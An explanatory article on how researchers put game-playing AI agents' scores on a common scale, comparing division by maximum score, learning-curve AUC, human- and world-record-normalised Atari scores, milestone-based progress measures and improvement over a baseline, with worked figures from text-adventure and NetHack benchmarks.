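# Comparing AI agents across games with different score scales: normalising by the maximum score and putting error bars on a few seeds

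## Background: games, scores and repeated runs

Researchers often compare AI agents by having them play games. Games are scored automatically, so nobody has to judge the play afterwards, and two agents' scores on the same game can be compared directly. One game is a narrow test, so researchers usually test every method on a *suite*, a fixed set of games. The games in a suite rarely use the same scoring scale. For example, a complete solution earns 7 points in one text adventure and 360 in another. Luck also changes the score from one attempt to the next. To conclude that one method plays better than another, researchers have to put the scores on a common scale, combine them, and judge how much of the gap luck could explain.

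The thing under comparison is an *agent method*: everything that decides the next move. Some methods are trained players, neural networks that start with no knowledge of the game and adjust their internal weights over a huge number of moves. Others take a finished large language model, leave its weights alone, and add some way of using memory, so that one attempt can inform the next. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, compare six methods that all run on the same language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and differ in what they carry over between attempts:

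- Static carries over nothing.
- Memory pastes the transcripts of earlier attempts into the model's input and drops the oldest when space runs out.
- Reflexion has the model write a short critique after each attempt and read its critiques before the next.
- EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions, memory and tools between attempts.
- ACE maintains a playbook of strategies, which a language model tidies from time to time.
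- APEX, their own method, keeps a map of sub-goals and steers the agent towards branches it has not tried.

### The Jericho games

These six methods played text adventures from Jericho, a free software package that Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues introduced in *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019). Jericho connects a program to games written for human players, including commercial titles such as Zork and games by hobbyists. The game prints a description of a place, the player types a command of a few words, and the game prints what happened. Microsoft Research's *By making text-based games more accessible to RL agents* describes the opening of Zork I, in which the player finds a field and a white house with a boarded door, then tries a series of commands, "not all of them fruitful", before finding a window ajar. A vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word commands, of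 which perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment.

According to Jericho's documentation page, *Frotz Environment*, Jericho returns the game's reply, the points just earned and a signal for whether the game is over after each command. Most commands earn nothing. Hausknecht and colleagues print a transcript in which a trained player called DRRN works through Zork I. It opens a mailbox, takes a leaflet, walks round the house and opens the window, all for no points. The sixth command, climbing into the kitchen, earns 10. The player then pushes a rug aside, opens the trap door underneath, picks up a lantern and a sword, and earns 25 for going down into the cellar. Four commands later it takes a painting for another 4. Only three of the fifteen commands scored, for a total of 39 points. The *raw score* is the total that the game itself awards.

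Whoever wrote a game also decided how many points it would hold. Jericho's *Quick-start* guide ends its example program by printing the score "out of" this maximum. The table below lists it for ten games, next to the number of commands in a complete solution, both as Hausknecht and colleagues give them. (ZTUU is short for *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground*.)

| Game | Maximum score | Commands in a full solution |
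|---|---|---|
| Zork III | 7 | 273 |
| Library | 30 | 52 |
| Temple | 35 | 182 |
| Balances | 51 | 122 |
| Pentari | 70 | 34 |
| ZTUU | 100 | 84 |
| Ludicorp | 150 | 364 |
| Deephome | 300 | 327 |
| Zork I | 350 | 400 |
| Detective | 360 | 51 |

A game's maximum score is a poor guide to its length or difficulty. Detective has the highest maximum in the table but takes only 51 commands, and Hausknecht and colleagues call it one of the easiest games in the suite. Zork III takes 273 commands and has a maximum score of 7.

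A stuck player could keep typing forever, so researchers set a *step limit*, a cap on the number of commands. Hausknecht and colleagues stopped play after 100 valid commands. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also use 100 steps for the main results of *TALES*, a benchmark they have since extended to models from late 2026. They run 54 Jericho games and tell the model little more than to aim for the highest score, answer with a single short phrase, and try the "help" command when stuck. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 24.9% of the available score within 100 steps and 66.9% within 500.

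### Episodes, runs and seeds

An *episode* is one playthrough of a game. It can end with the player winning, dying or reaching the step limit. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) tested commercial chatbots on Zork I and also let them quit by typing "I give up".

A single episode is a poor test of a method with memory, because the memory starts out empty. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the agent play the same game many times in a row. The game restarts from the same position each time, so any lasting improvement has to come from what the agent carried over from earlier episodes.

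A *run* is one repeat of the whole experiment on a game, with nothing carried over from the other repeats. The length of a run varies widely between studies. Gerrits counts a single episode of up to 500 moves as a run, and gives each combination of chatbot and instructions five runs. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-TTL*, use five runs of six episodes. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, a suite of 20 newly written text games, ask for three runs per game, each with five or ten episodes. Hausknecht and colleagues trained DRRN five times on every game, with 1.6 million moves in each run.

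Episodes within a run are not independent when the agent keeps its memory between them. If an agent happens to find a good route in its third episode and remembers it, it will probably score well in the fourth and fifth too, but all three scores depend on one lucky discovery. A new run, starting with an empty memory, might never find that route. The APEX comparison reports the mean of episodes 46 to 50, which share one continuing memory, so those five scores cannot count as five runs. Information can also carry over between separate runs. Gerrits started a new conversation for each run, but the chatbots still had access to earlier chats and may have used them.

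Runs of the same method differ because both the game and the player make random choices. In Zork I, for example, whether a sword stroke hits the troll depends partly on chance. A computer derives such choices from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers. Jericho lets the experimenter set the game's seed. By default it uses the seed that makes its stored solution work, if it has one, and otherwise a seed that changes with the clock. The game's seed does not affect the language model, which usually picks its words partly at random as well. Cui and colleagues try to control the randomness in both the game and the model. Where a model allows it, they fix its seed and set its randomness to zero.

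Papers often write "five seeds" when they mean five runs. This is usually harmless, but the number of seeds can differ from the number of runs. In Learn2Play Bench, for example, one fixed seed generates each game, and the agent plays that game in three independent runs.

### Mean and standard deviation

Take three runs of some method on Zork I that end with 30, 40 and 50 points. The *mean* is their sum divided by their number, 120 / 3 = 40. Another method might score 39, 40 and 41. Its mean is also 40, yet its runs agree far better, and the *standard deviation* puts a number on the difference. It measures how far single runs typically lie from their mean. For $n$ runs with scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and mean $\bar{x}$, the usual formula is

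$$s = \sqrt{\frac{(x_1-\bar{x})^2 + \dots + (x_n-\bar{x})^2}{n-1}}$$

For the first method, the distances from the mean are −10, 0 and 10. Their squares add up to 200, dividing by 2 gives 100, and the square root is 10. For the second method, the same steps give 1.

The divisor is $n-1$ because the mean is calculated from the same few scores, so it tends to be slightly closer to them than the true mean is. Some software divides by $n$ instead. The difference is negligible with hundreds of runs, but with three, dividing by $n$ lowers the first method's standard deviation from 10 to about 8.2.

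The standard deviation depends on the game as well as the player. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) reports means and standard deviations over ten seeds for small arcade and puzzle games. Scores varied widely across seeds in 2048 and Doodle Jump but hardly varied in Chrome Dino and Minesweeper. Many papers report the standard error instead, which estimates the uncertainty of the mean and is smaller than the standard deviation whenever there is more than one run.

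### What a table of raw scores hides

The APEX comparison covers all ten games listed above except Library. The table below shows its raw scores. Li and colleagues don't report an average across games, so the last column adds the unweighted mean of the nine scores.

| Method | Zork III | Temple | Balances | Pentari | ZTUU | Ludicorp | Deephome | Zork I | Detective | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
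| Static | 2.8 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 17.2 | 39.8 | 70.0 | 18.5 |
| Memory | 2.4 | 6.2 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 46.0 | 130.0 | 27.8 |
| Reflexion | 3.0 | 9.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 35.0 | 29.6 | 59.8 | 144.0 | 35.0 |
| EvoTest | 2.4 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 48.0 | 56.8 | 42.0 | 314.0 | 59.1 |
| ACE | 2.2 | 7.2 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 3.4 | 19.2 | 8.4 | 46.0 | 198.0 | 35.7 |
| APEX | 4.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 | 58.8 | 103.4 | 73.0 | 322.0 | 75.6 |

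The rows are very hard to interpret without the list of maximum scores. Static earned 40% of the available points in Zork III (2.8 out of 7) but only 11% in Zork I (39.8 out of 350), even though its raw score was much higher in Zork I. A high raw score also doesn't necessarily reflect skill. When Hausknecht and colleagues had a program pick at random from a dozen stock commands such as "north" and "take all", it averaged 113.7 points in Detective, more than Static scores here.

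APEX scores highest on all nine games, so any sensible average ranks it first. Reflexion beats ACE on every game except Pentari and Detective, but ACE has the higher plain average, 35.7 to 35.0, because its 54-point lead in Detective outweighs Reflexion's combined lead on the other eight games. Without Detective, Reflexion averages 21.4 and ACE 15.4.

A game dominates a plain average when the methods' scores on it are far apart, so a high maximum is only part of the reason. The six scores in Detective run from 70 to 322. In Zork I, whose maximum is almost the same, they run only from 39.8 to 73 because no method gets far, so Zork I affects the ranking much less. Zork III has almost no effect. A method that went from zero to a perfect solution there would add 7 points to its total, as much as a 2% improvement in Detective.

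Lou and colleagues report a plain average of this kind over Detective, Zork I and Temple, alongside a second measure that takes each game's maximum score into account. Their method, Meta-TTL, learns in advance how to coach a player between episodes. It averages 103.74 points, against 86.80 for the runner-up, EvoTest, and Detective accounts for 93% of that lead. A version of Meta-TTL with untrained coaching beats Static on both Zork I and Temple but has a lower average, 55.01 to 55.61, because it scores 8 points less on Detective.

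### Three decisions in every comparison

Researchers who report results on a suite of games choose a scale for each game, a way to average across games, and what uncertainty to show. Not all papers state these choices explicitly, and some make them by omitting information.

Results can be reported as raw scores or as *normalised scores*, which put every game on a common range, usually 0 to 1. Hausknecht and colleagues report the raw score for each game, then divide each score by the game's maximum to produce a single figure for overall progress. The APEX table lists only raw scores.

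Averages usually count every game once, as in Hausknecht and colleagues and Cui and colleagues. Li and colleagues give each of the five hardest games in Learn2Play Bench three times the weight of each of the other fifteen, so the two groups carry equal weight. If a paper prints no average, readers will estimate one by eye and will probably notice the large numbers first.

The uncertainty may be a standard deviation, as in the shaded bands around Hausknecht and colleagues' learning curves, or a standard error, as in the charts of Gerrits and of Lou and colleagues. The APEX table shows neither, so a reader can't tell how much another run might have changed the 0.8-point difference between Reflexion and ACE in Zork III.

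## Dividing each score by the game's maximum

The usual way to put games on one scale is to divide each raw score by the most points the game can award. If an agent scores $s$ points in a game whose *maximum achievable score* is $M$, its normalised score is

$$z = \frac{s}{M}$$

A score of zero normalises to 0 and the maximum score normalises to 1, or 100%. An agent that scores 35 points in Zork I, whose maximum is 350, has a normalised score of 0.1. Most papers take $M$ to be the maximum score stated by the game, however many commands it takes to reach it.

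For a suite of $G$ games, the average is

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{s_1}{M_1} + \frac{s_2}{M_2} + \dots + \frac{s_G}{M_G}\right)$$

Each score has to be divided by its game's maximum before the scores are averaged. Dividing a method's total points by the sum of the maxima also gives a percentage, but it ranks the methods exactly as their average raw scores do, because every method's total is divided by the same number.

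### From a competition rule to a habit

In *The Text-Based Adventure AI Competition*, Atkinson, Baier and colleagues (2018) describe a contest they ran for programs that play text adventures. In 2016 and 2017 every entrant played a single game written for the contest. Two of the 2017 programs scored nothing because they could not get past the opening puzzle, which the organisers had assumed was simple. For 2018 the organisers switched to 20 existing games and gave each program 1,000 commands per game. The maximum scores now differed widely, so they averaged percentages instead of points, because they thought 1 point out of 10 should count for more than 1 point out of 500. Dividing by the maximum makes a point worth 10% in the small game and 0.2% in the large one.

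The 2018 winner was NAIL, a program that follows hand-written rules for exploring, picking things up and trying likely verbs on whatever it finds. It earned an average of 2.56% of the available points. In *NAIL*, Hausknecht, Loynd and colleagues (2019) report that their main measure while building the program was the same kind of average, taken over 56 games.

Hausknecht and colleagues carried the measure over to Jericho later that year. They compared four players: one that picks stock commands at random, NAIL, and two trained players, DRRN and TDQN. DRRN chooses from a list of commands that will work at that moment. TDQN has to assemble its commands from templates and a word list. The averages were:

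| Player | Average share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.8% |
| NAIL | 4.9% |
| TDQN | 6.1% |
| DRRN | 10.7% |

The raw scores in the same paper nearly reproduce these figures. The paper's text mentions 32 games, but its table has 33 rows. Averaging all 33 gives 1.8%, 4.8%, 6.0% and 10.4%, which doesn't change the ranking.

Dividing by the maximum makes each point count for more in games with a low maximum. In Zork III, NAIL scored 1.8 points out of 7, or 25.7%. In Zork I, Spellbreaker, Sorcerer, Ludicorp and Deephome it scored 77 points in total, but those games have maximums between 150 and 600, and the five percentages add up to 20.9. The 1.8 points in Zork III therefore raise NAIL's average more than the other 77 do.

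### The area under a learning curve

He and colleagues wanted one number for a whole session in which an agent plays the same game over and over, and they built the same division into it. Write $K$ for the number of episodes in the session (50 in their experiments), $R(e)$ for the points scored in episode $e$, and $R_{\max}$ for the maximum in a single episode. Their measure is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{R(1) + R(2) + \dots + R(K)}{K \cdot R_{\max}}$$

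AUC stands for "area under the curve". If you draw each episode's score as a bar one unit wide, the total area of the bars is the sum in the numerator. An agent that got the maximum score in every episode would fill a rectangle $K$ wide and $R_{\max}$ high, whose area is the denominator. The AUC is the fraction of that rectangle that the bars fill.

In a made-up game with a maximum score of 50, an agent scores 5, 10, 20, 30 and 35 over a session of five episodes. The scores add up to 100, and five perfect episodes would add up to 250, so the AUC is 100 / 250 = 0.4. Dividing each score by 50 first gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, whose mean is also 0.4. The AUC is therefore $s/M$ with the agent's mean score per episode as $s$. Multiplying the AUC by the game's maximum converts it back to points, so the 0.14 that He and colleagues report for EvoTest in Zork I is 0.14 × 350 = 49 points per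 episode.

An agent that scored 20 in all five episodes would also have an AUC of 0.4, without ever improving. Reaching a good level early raises a method's AUC, but a slow learner and a steady player who starts higher can have the same AUC. He and colleagues therefore plot the learning curves as well. In the APEX comparison, Li and colleagues use only the last five of 50 episodes, so how long a method took to get good doesn't affect its result. In the made-up game, the final episode alone would give the learner 0.7 and the steady player 0.4. An AUC from one paper and a final score from another are not comparable, even if both use the same maximum.

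### Reflexion and ACE change places

The table below shows the raw scores from the APEX comparison as percentages of the maximum scores that Hausknecht and colleagues list for Jericho.

| Method | Zork III | Temple | Balances | Pentari | ZTUU | Ludicorp | Deephome | Zork I | Detective | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 40.0 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 19.4 | 14.8 |
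| Memory | 34.3 | 17.7 | 25.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 13.1 | 36.1 | 17.5 |
| Reflexion | 42.9 | 25.7 | 39.2 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 23.3 | 9.9 | 17.1 | 40.0 | 24.2 |
| EvoTest | 34.3 | 28.6 | 35.3 | 22.9 | 25.0 | 32.0 | 18.9 | 12.0 | 87.2 | 32.9 |
| ACE | 31.4 | 20.6 | 35.3 | 27.1 | 3.4 | 12.8 | 2.8 | 13.1 | 55.0 | 22.4 |
| APEX | 65.7 | 59.4 | 45.1 | 65.7 | 29.0 | 39.2 | 34.5 | 20.9 | 89.4 | 49.9 |

Four of the six methods keep the rank they had in the plain average, while Reflexion and ACE swap places. ACE averaged 35.7 points on raw scores and Reflexion averaged 35.0. Dividing each score by the game's maximum puts Reflexion ahead, 24.2% to 22.4%.

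ACE's raw total over the nine games is 321.4 points, and 198 of them, or 62%, come from Detective. Dividing each score by the game's maximum reduces Detective's share of ACE's total to 27%. ACE then leads Reflexion by 15.0 percentage points in Detective and 12.9 in Pentari. Reflexion's leads in the other seven games add up to 43.6, more than ACE's two leads combined, so Reflexion overtakes ACE. Dividing the summed points by the summed maxima would have kept ACE ahead, with 22.6% to Reflexion's 22.2%.

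Reflexion's new lead is fragile. Its biggest advantage is in Zork III, where it averaged 3.0 points to ACE's 2.2, a difference of 11.4 percentage points after normalising. Both averages come from five episodes, so the totals were only 15 points and 11. If Reflexion had averaged about 1.9 in that game, the two methods would have tied overall. Leaving Zork III out shrinks the lead from 1.8 percentage points to 0.5. The raw ranking was no more robust, since ACE would have lost its lead with 6 points fewer in Detective. The methods are so close that the choice of scale decides their order, and I would not treat either order as evidence about which one plays better.

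### What one point is worth

Dividing by $M$ gives every raw point a weight of $1/M$. The table lists that weight for each of the ten games, in percentage points of the game's own score. The last column estimates how many commands in a full solution earn points, by dividing the length of the solution by the average number of commands between rewards. Both figures come from Hausknecht and colleagues, who round the second.

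| Game | Maximum | Value of one point | Scoring commands (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork III | 7 | 14.3 | 7 |
| Library | 30 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Temple | 35 | 2.9 | 9 |
| Balances | 51 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Pentari | 70 | 1.4 | 7 |
| ZTUU | 100 | 1.0 | 17 |
| Ludicorp | 150 | 0.67 | 90 |
| Deephome | 300 | 0.33 | 55 |
| Zork I | 350 | 0.29 | 44 |
| Detective | 360 | 0.28 | 25 |

One point in Zork III therefore counts as much as 51 points in Detective. Reflexion leads ACE by 0.8 points in Zork III, which offsets 41 of the 54 points by which it trails ACE in Detective. An extra point in Zork III raises a nine-game average by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for an extra point in Zork I.

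Normalised scores also move in larger jumps when a game's maximum is small. An episode of Zork III that loses no points can end on only eight scores, from 0 to 7, and one lucky discovery is worth 14.3 percentage points. Two Jericho games, 9:05 and Moonlit, have a maximum of 1, so an episode scores either 0% or 100%. A larger maximum doesn't guarantee smaller jumps. Pentari has a maximum of 70 points but only about seven commands that earn any, so a typical reward moves the normalised score about as far as in Zork III. Ludicorp's maximum is about twice Pentari's, but its points are split into about 90 small rewards.

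Detective still separates the six methods in the APEX comparison more than any other game, but by a much smaller margin. On raw scores, the best and worst methods differed by 252 points in Detective and 2.4 points in Zork III, a ratio of 105 to 1. After dividing by each game's maximum, the gaps are 70.0 and 34.3 percentage points, a ratio of about 2 to 1.

### What the division guarantees

A game's author could multiply every reward by the same number without making the game any harder or easier. The normalised score ignores such a change, because the multiplier $c$ cancels:

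$$\frac{c \cdot s}{c \cdot M} = \frac{s}{M}$$

Unlike a normalised average, a plain average can change when a game's points are rescaled. Suppose Zork III awarded 50 points wherever it now awards 1, for a maximum of 350. Reflexion would have 150 points there and ACE 110. The plain averages would become 51.4 for Reflexion and 47.7 for ACE, so Reflexion would take the lead even though neither method had played differently. The normalised averages would stay at 24.2% and 22.4%.

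Dividing by the maximum corrects for differences in scale, but not for differences in starting score. Advent gives every player 36 of its 350 points at the start, so an agent that earns no more points still gets a normalised score of 10.3%. Scores can also be negative in games that take points away. DRRN averaged −3.5 out of 25 in Dragon, or −14%.

$M$ is also useful because it depends only on the game, whichever agent is playing. Adding a seventh method to the APEX table would leave the other six rows unchanged, and it could not make Reflexion and ACE swap back. Later researchers can also compare their own results with published ones, as long as the conditions match. Small differences in conditions are easy to miss. For example, He and colleagues stop an episode after 110 commands, and Li and colleagues stop after 120.

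Dividing each score by the game's maximum never changes which method is ahead within a single game. It only determines how much a lead in one game offsets a deficit in another.

### Do equal fractions mean equal achievement?

Dividing each score by the game's maximum is fair only if equal fractions represent equal achievements. A tenth of the points in one game must represent as much achievement as a tenth in any other, and the first tenth of a game's points as much as the last.

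Cui and colleagues argue that a game's scoring rules mark significant milestones in solving it. Atkinson and colleagues point out that leaving the rewards to many different game authors keeps the researchers' own preferences out of the scoring. But each game author chose rewards to suit one game and had no reason to match them to the rewards in other authors' games.

Dividing by the maximum can give random play in one game a slightly higher score than correct play in another. Hausknecht and colleagues' random player, with a limit of 1,000 commands, averaged 31.6% in Detective. In Zork I, Cui and colleagues followed a *walkthrough*, a list of commands that solves the game, and had earned 29.1% after 100 commands. Other games give no credit for partial progress. The solution to Weapon has 72 commands and a single reward at the end, so a player who gets only the first 71 right scores 0%.

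Points within one game can differ just as much in how hard they are to earn. In Zork I, DRRN earned 39 points, or 11.1% of the maximum, with its first fifteen commands. Hausknecht and colleagues observe that agents explore the opening areas well but soon get stuck underground, where they face darkness, mazes and fights and can carry only a few things. Cui and colleagues describe the same pattern in a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached 40 points by its 71st command and spent its last 30 commands wandering through rooms it had already visited. In the APEX comparison, Static averages 39.8 points with no memory of earlier attempts, and APEX averages 73.0 after dozens of episodes of practice. Dividing by the maximum gives 11.4% for Static's easy points and 9.5% for the 33.2 harder points that separate the two agents.

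The walkthroughs also show that games spread their rewards unevenly. The table gives Cui and colleagues' figures for the percentage of the maximum score earned after a given number of commands.

| Game | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balances | 58.8 | 58.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Zork I | 18.0 | 29.1 | 41.7 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Murdac | 6.8 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 48.0 | 99.6 |
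| Anchorhead | 5.0 | 11.0 | 29.0 | 41.0 | 52.0 |

In Balances, the second 50 commands add no points. In Murdac, a player who has correctly carried out 200 commands has the same 18% as one who stopped after 100. Zork I gives more points per command towards the end, with 58% of its points in the last 200 commands. Someone who knows the solution can score these late points in relatively few commands. They are hard because a player has to work out the solution first, and a count of commands leaves out that effort.

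Easy points matter most when scores are low. Atkinson and colleagues found that many of the points in their contest came just from starting the game, typing "get all" in the first room, or walking in some direction. A program that chose at random among eight simple commands averaged 1.66%, which was higher than the scores of three of the four entrants. The organisers suspected that those three had wasted their commands on large vocabularies and on strategies that suited other games.

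Hausknecht, Loynd and colleagues measured the effect by switching on NAIL's parts one at a time over the Jericho games. With only the command "look", it averaged 0.53% of the maximum score, because some games start with a score above zero. Walking around raised this to 1.2%, and typing "take all" in every new place raised it to 1.6%. The complete program reached about 3.7%, so more than two fifths of its score required no puzzle-solving. Examining objects and trying out verbs on them supplied most of the rest.

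The same team found that the score often failed to register real improvements in NAIL, because many games give their first reward only after a long chain of steps. In Balances, the player has to search some furniture, find a box, reach a valley, search a pile of oats and pick up a scroll. A player who has done all but the last step scores zero, the same as one who never left the first room. The team therefore wrote a checklist of such steps for each of the 56 games and tracked both NAIL's score and the share of steps it completed. This gave them a finer measure, but they had to write every checklist by hand, and the lists stop at the first reward.

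APEX ranks first however much a percentage point in each game is worth, but the order of Reflexion and ACE depends on those values. ACE's largest advantages are in Detective and Pentari, and Reflexion's are in Zork III and Ludicorp. Ranking the two therefore requires deciding how much a percentage point in one of these games is worth in another, which can't be determined from the maximum scores alone.

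The problem grows when a suite mixes different kinds of games. The full TALES benchmark adds 68 shorter tasks to its 54 Jericho games and gives every task the same weight. Twelve of the shorter tasks are household tasks whose solutions average about six commands. Completing one raises the overall score as much as going from zero to the maximum score in Anchorhead, which takes 531 commands. A model that solved all 68 short tasks and scored nothing in Jericho would get 55.7% overall, while the highest overall score in Cui and colleagues' table is 64.2%. They acknowledge that points in Jericho take far more effort to earn, and they report a separate average for each group of games.

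## Other ways to put games on one scale

Dividing by the maximum score works only for games that have one. Many arcade games go on for as long as the player survives, so nobody knows what a full score would be. Other games have an end so hard to reach that every method being compared has a normalised score close to zero. For such games, researchers need other reference points, such as the scores of simple programs, of people, or of the competing methods themselves.

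Most of the alternatives share one formula. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, presented a software package that lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. They also compared several ways of normalising the scores. Each one picks a low reference score $r_{\min}$ and a high one $r_{\max}$ for every game, and computes

$$z = \frac{s - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

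A method that matches the low reference gets 0, and one that matches the high reference gets 1. Dividing by the maximum score $M$ is the case where $r_{\min} = 0$ and $r_{\max} = M$.

### Simple programs as the reference

The easiest reference to obtain is a program that presses buttons at random. Bellemare and colleagues set $r_{\min}$ to 0 and $r_{\max}$ to the absolute value of the random program's average score. A normalised score of 3 then means three times as many points as random play.

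Dividing by the random program's score works badly when random play earns almost nothing. In Freeway the random program averages 0.0 to one decimal place, while learning agents average between 11 and 19 points, so their normalised scores are in the thousands. In Asteroids the random program averages 1,527 points and the best learning agent only 907, which gives a normalised score of 0.59. Points that every player gets at the start also distort this scale. An agent with 30 points against 10 for random play scores 3.0, but if the game gives every player an extra 100 points, the same agent scores 130 / 110, or about 1.2.

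A larger set of simple programs gives a more reliable range. Bellemare and colleagues used 37: the random program, 18 that each repeat a single joystick action, and 18 that do the same but act at random 5% of the time. The lowest and highest averages in the set become $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, so a normalised score above 1 means that a method beat all 37 programs. In Freeway, the best of the 37 averages 22.5 points and the best learning agent averages 19.1, which normalises to 0.85, so learning gave no advantage over the best simple program.

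This method fails in games that none of the simple programs can play. In Zaxxon, the best of them averages 2 points, while a learning agent called LSH averages 3,365, which normalises to about 1,680. That one result adds about 31 to LSH's average normalised score over 55 games, and Bellemare and colleagues found that LSH's apparent superiority came entirely from Zaxxon.

### Human scores and world records

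The *human-normalised score* puts random play at 0% and a human player at 100%:

$$z = \frac{s - s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{random}}}$$

*GDI* (2021) traces the popularity of this measure to DQN, a 2015 program that reached human level in many Atari games. Researchers still use the random and human scores that DQN's developers published. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them for 26 games. Like a game's maximum, these scores stay the same when researchers add a new method to the comparison.

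The table applies five of these methods to UCT, a program that Bellemare and colleagues tested. UCT tries out moves on a copy of the game before making them. The two papers used different playing conditions, so the percentages only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Game | Random | Human | UCT | UCT, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 100.0 | 833% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 364.4 | 1,259% |
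| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21.0 | 118% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 5,132.4 | 12% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 100.0 | 0.1% |

UCT gets the highest possible score in both Boxing and Pong, but Boxing counts seven times as much because the human player was far below the limit there and close to it in Pong. The average of the five percentages, 444%, hides the fact that UCT hardly scores in Private Eye.

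Human-normalised scores also depend heavily on which human is the reference. Bellemare and colleagues recorded a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game and averaged 156 points in Seaquest. The professional player in the DQN references averaged 42,055. BASS, one of the learning agents, scored 665, which is 1,158% of human performance when measured against the beginner and the random score from the same paper, but 1.4% when measured against the professional. Bellemare and colleagues add that people often play without trying to maximise their score, and that they bring knowledge from outside the game.

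Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) argued in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that even the usual human reference is far too low to support claims of superhuman play. They looked up world records for 58 games and found that the median record was about 4,400% on the human-normalised scale. Rainbow, a successor to DQN, had a median of about 200%, apparently twice as good as a person.

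They therefore proposed the world record as the 100% mark. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) writes out the formula, which simply replaces the human score with the record:

$$z = \frac{s - s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{record}} - s_{\text{random}}}$$

Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games. Its play was the same on both scales.

Records are hard to compare with agents' scores because people set many of them over several hours, while researchers usually stop an agent after 5 or 30 minutes of game time. In easy games such as Atlantis an agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend letting an episode continue unless the agent goes five minutes without a reward. When they re-tested Rainbow, its mean record-normalised score was 14.9% with a 5-minute limit and 24.5% without one.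 Three of the 61 games they ran had no registered record, and any record can be broken, so a paper has to state which list it used.

Fixed reference scores do not make training conditions equal either. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives record-normalised scores for many agents on 57 games, but takes each agent's raw scores from an earlier paper. Some of those agents trained on 200 million frames and others on more than 10 billion.

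### Milestones

NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player descends through more than 50 levels, retrieves an amulet and climbs back out. It awards points for depth, kills and gold, among other things, but Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) point out in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* that experts can win while deliberately keeping their score low. A scale built on points could therefore rank a win below a long losing game that earned more points.

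*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) replaces points with a measure of progress, scoring each of its six game environments from 0 to 100. In three, an episode earns 100 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. In Crafter, a survival game, the score is the percentage of milestones reached, such as finding a resource or making a tool. In TextWorld, a text adventure, agents earn credit for completed subtasks.

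For NetHack, Paglieri and colleagues used records of human games. Let $d$ be the deepest dungeon level an agent reached, and $x$ its highest experience level, which reflects how strong its character has become. Two curves, $p_D$ and $p_X$, convert these levels into a human player's chance of eventually winning after getting that far. The agent's progress is the larger of the two:

$$\text{progress} = \max\big(p_D(d),\; p_X(x)\big)$$

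Level 1 on either curve counts as 0% and winning counts as 100%.

Taking the larger value credits both cautious players who build up a character and bold ones who go deep, but it also rewards recklessness. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes an early attempt in which Claude Opus 5.5 dug straight down to dungeon level 11 with a character still at experience level 1. The character had at most 18 hit points and soon died, with a game score of 576. After more practice, the agent played a character with 94 hit points and scored 25,822. BALROG's formula would score the first attempt by how often people who reached dungeon level 11 went on to win, though most of them had presumably fought their way there and were much stronger.

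The choice of measure also changes how large an improvement looks. Cupiał and colleagues compared language models playing NetHack one keystroke at a time with the same models using ready-made routines, such as "explore" or "fight". Across 14 models, the routines raised average progress from 0.69% to 1.98% (a factor of 2.9), the game score from 84 to 318 (a factor of 3.8), and the deepest dungeon level from 1.19 to 2.88 (a factor of 2.4). Dungeon levels start at 1, though, so the number of levels descended rose from 0.19 to 1.88, about tenfold.

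On a scale from 0 to 100, the same improvement is only 1.3 percentage points. *AutoMem* (2026), which uses BALROG's measures, runs 40 episodes of MiniHack, a set of short tasks built from NetHack. Solving one more episode raises the MiniHack score by 2.5 points, nearly twice as much. Epoch AI's *BALROG* page lists 5 to 25 episodes for each environment and task. AutoMem uses five for NetHack, so one lucky deep descent into the dungeon can account for much of the average.

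### Improvement over a baseline

Some benchmarks ask how much a method improves on a given starting point. Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, gave seven coding agents a set of machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images or forecasting a time series. Each task comes with a working but basic program, and the agent has 40 to 120 minutes on one graphics card to train something better. For a task where higher scores are better, with baseline score $b$, the improvement is

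$$z = \frac{s - b}{b}$$

The sign flips where lower is better. The overall score is the mean improvement over the seven tasks.

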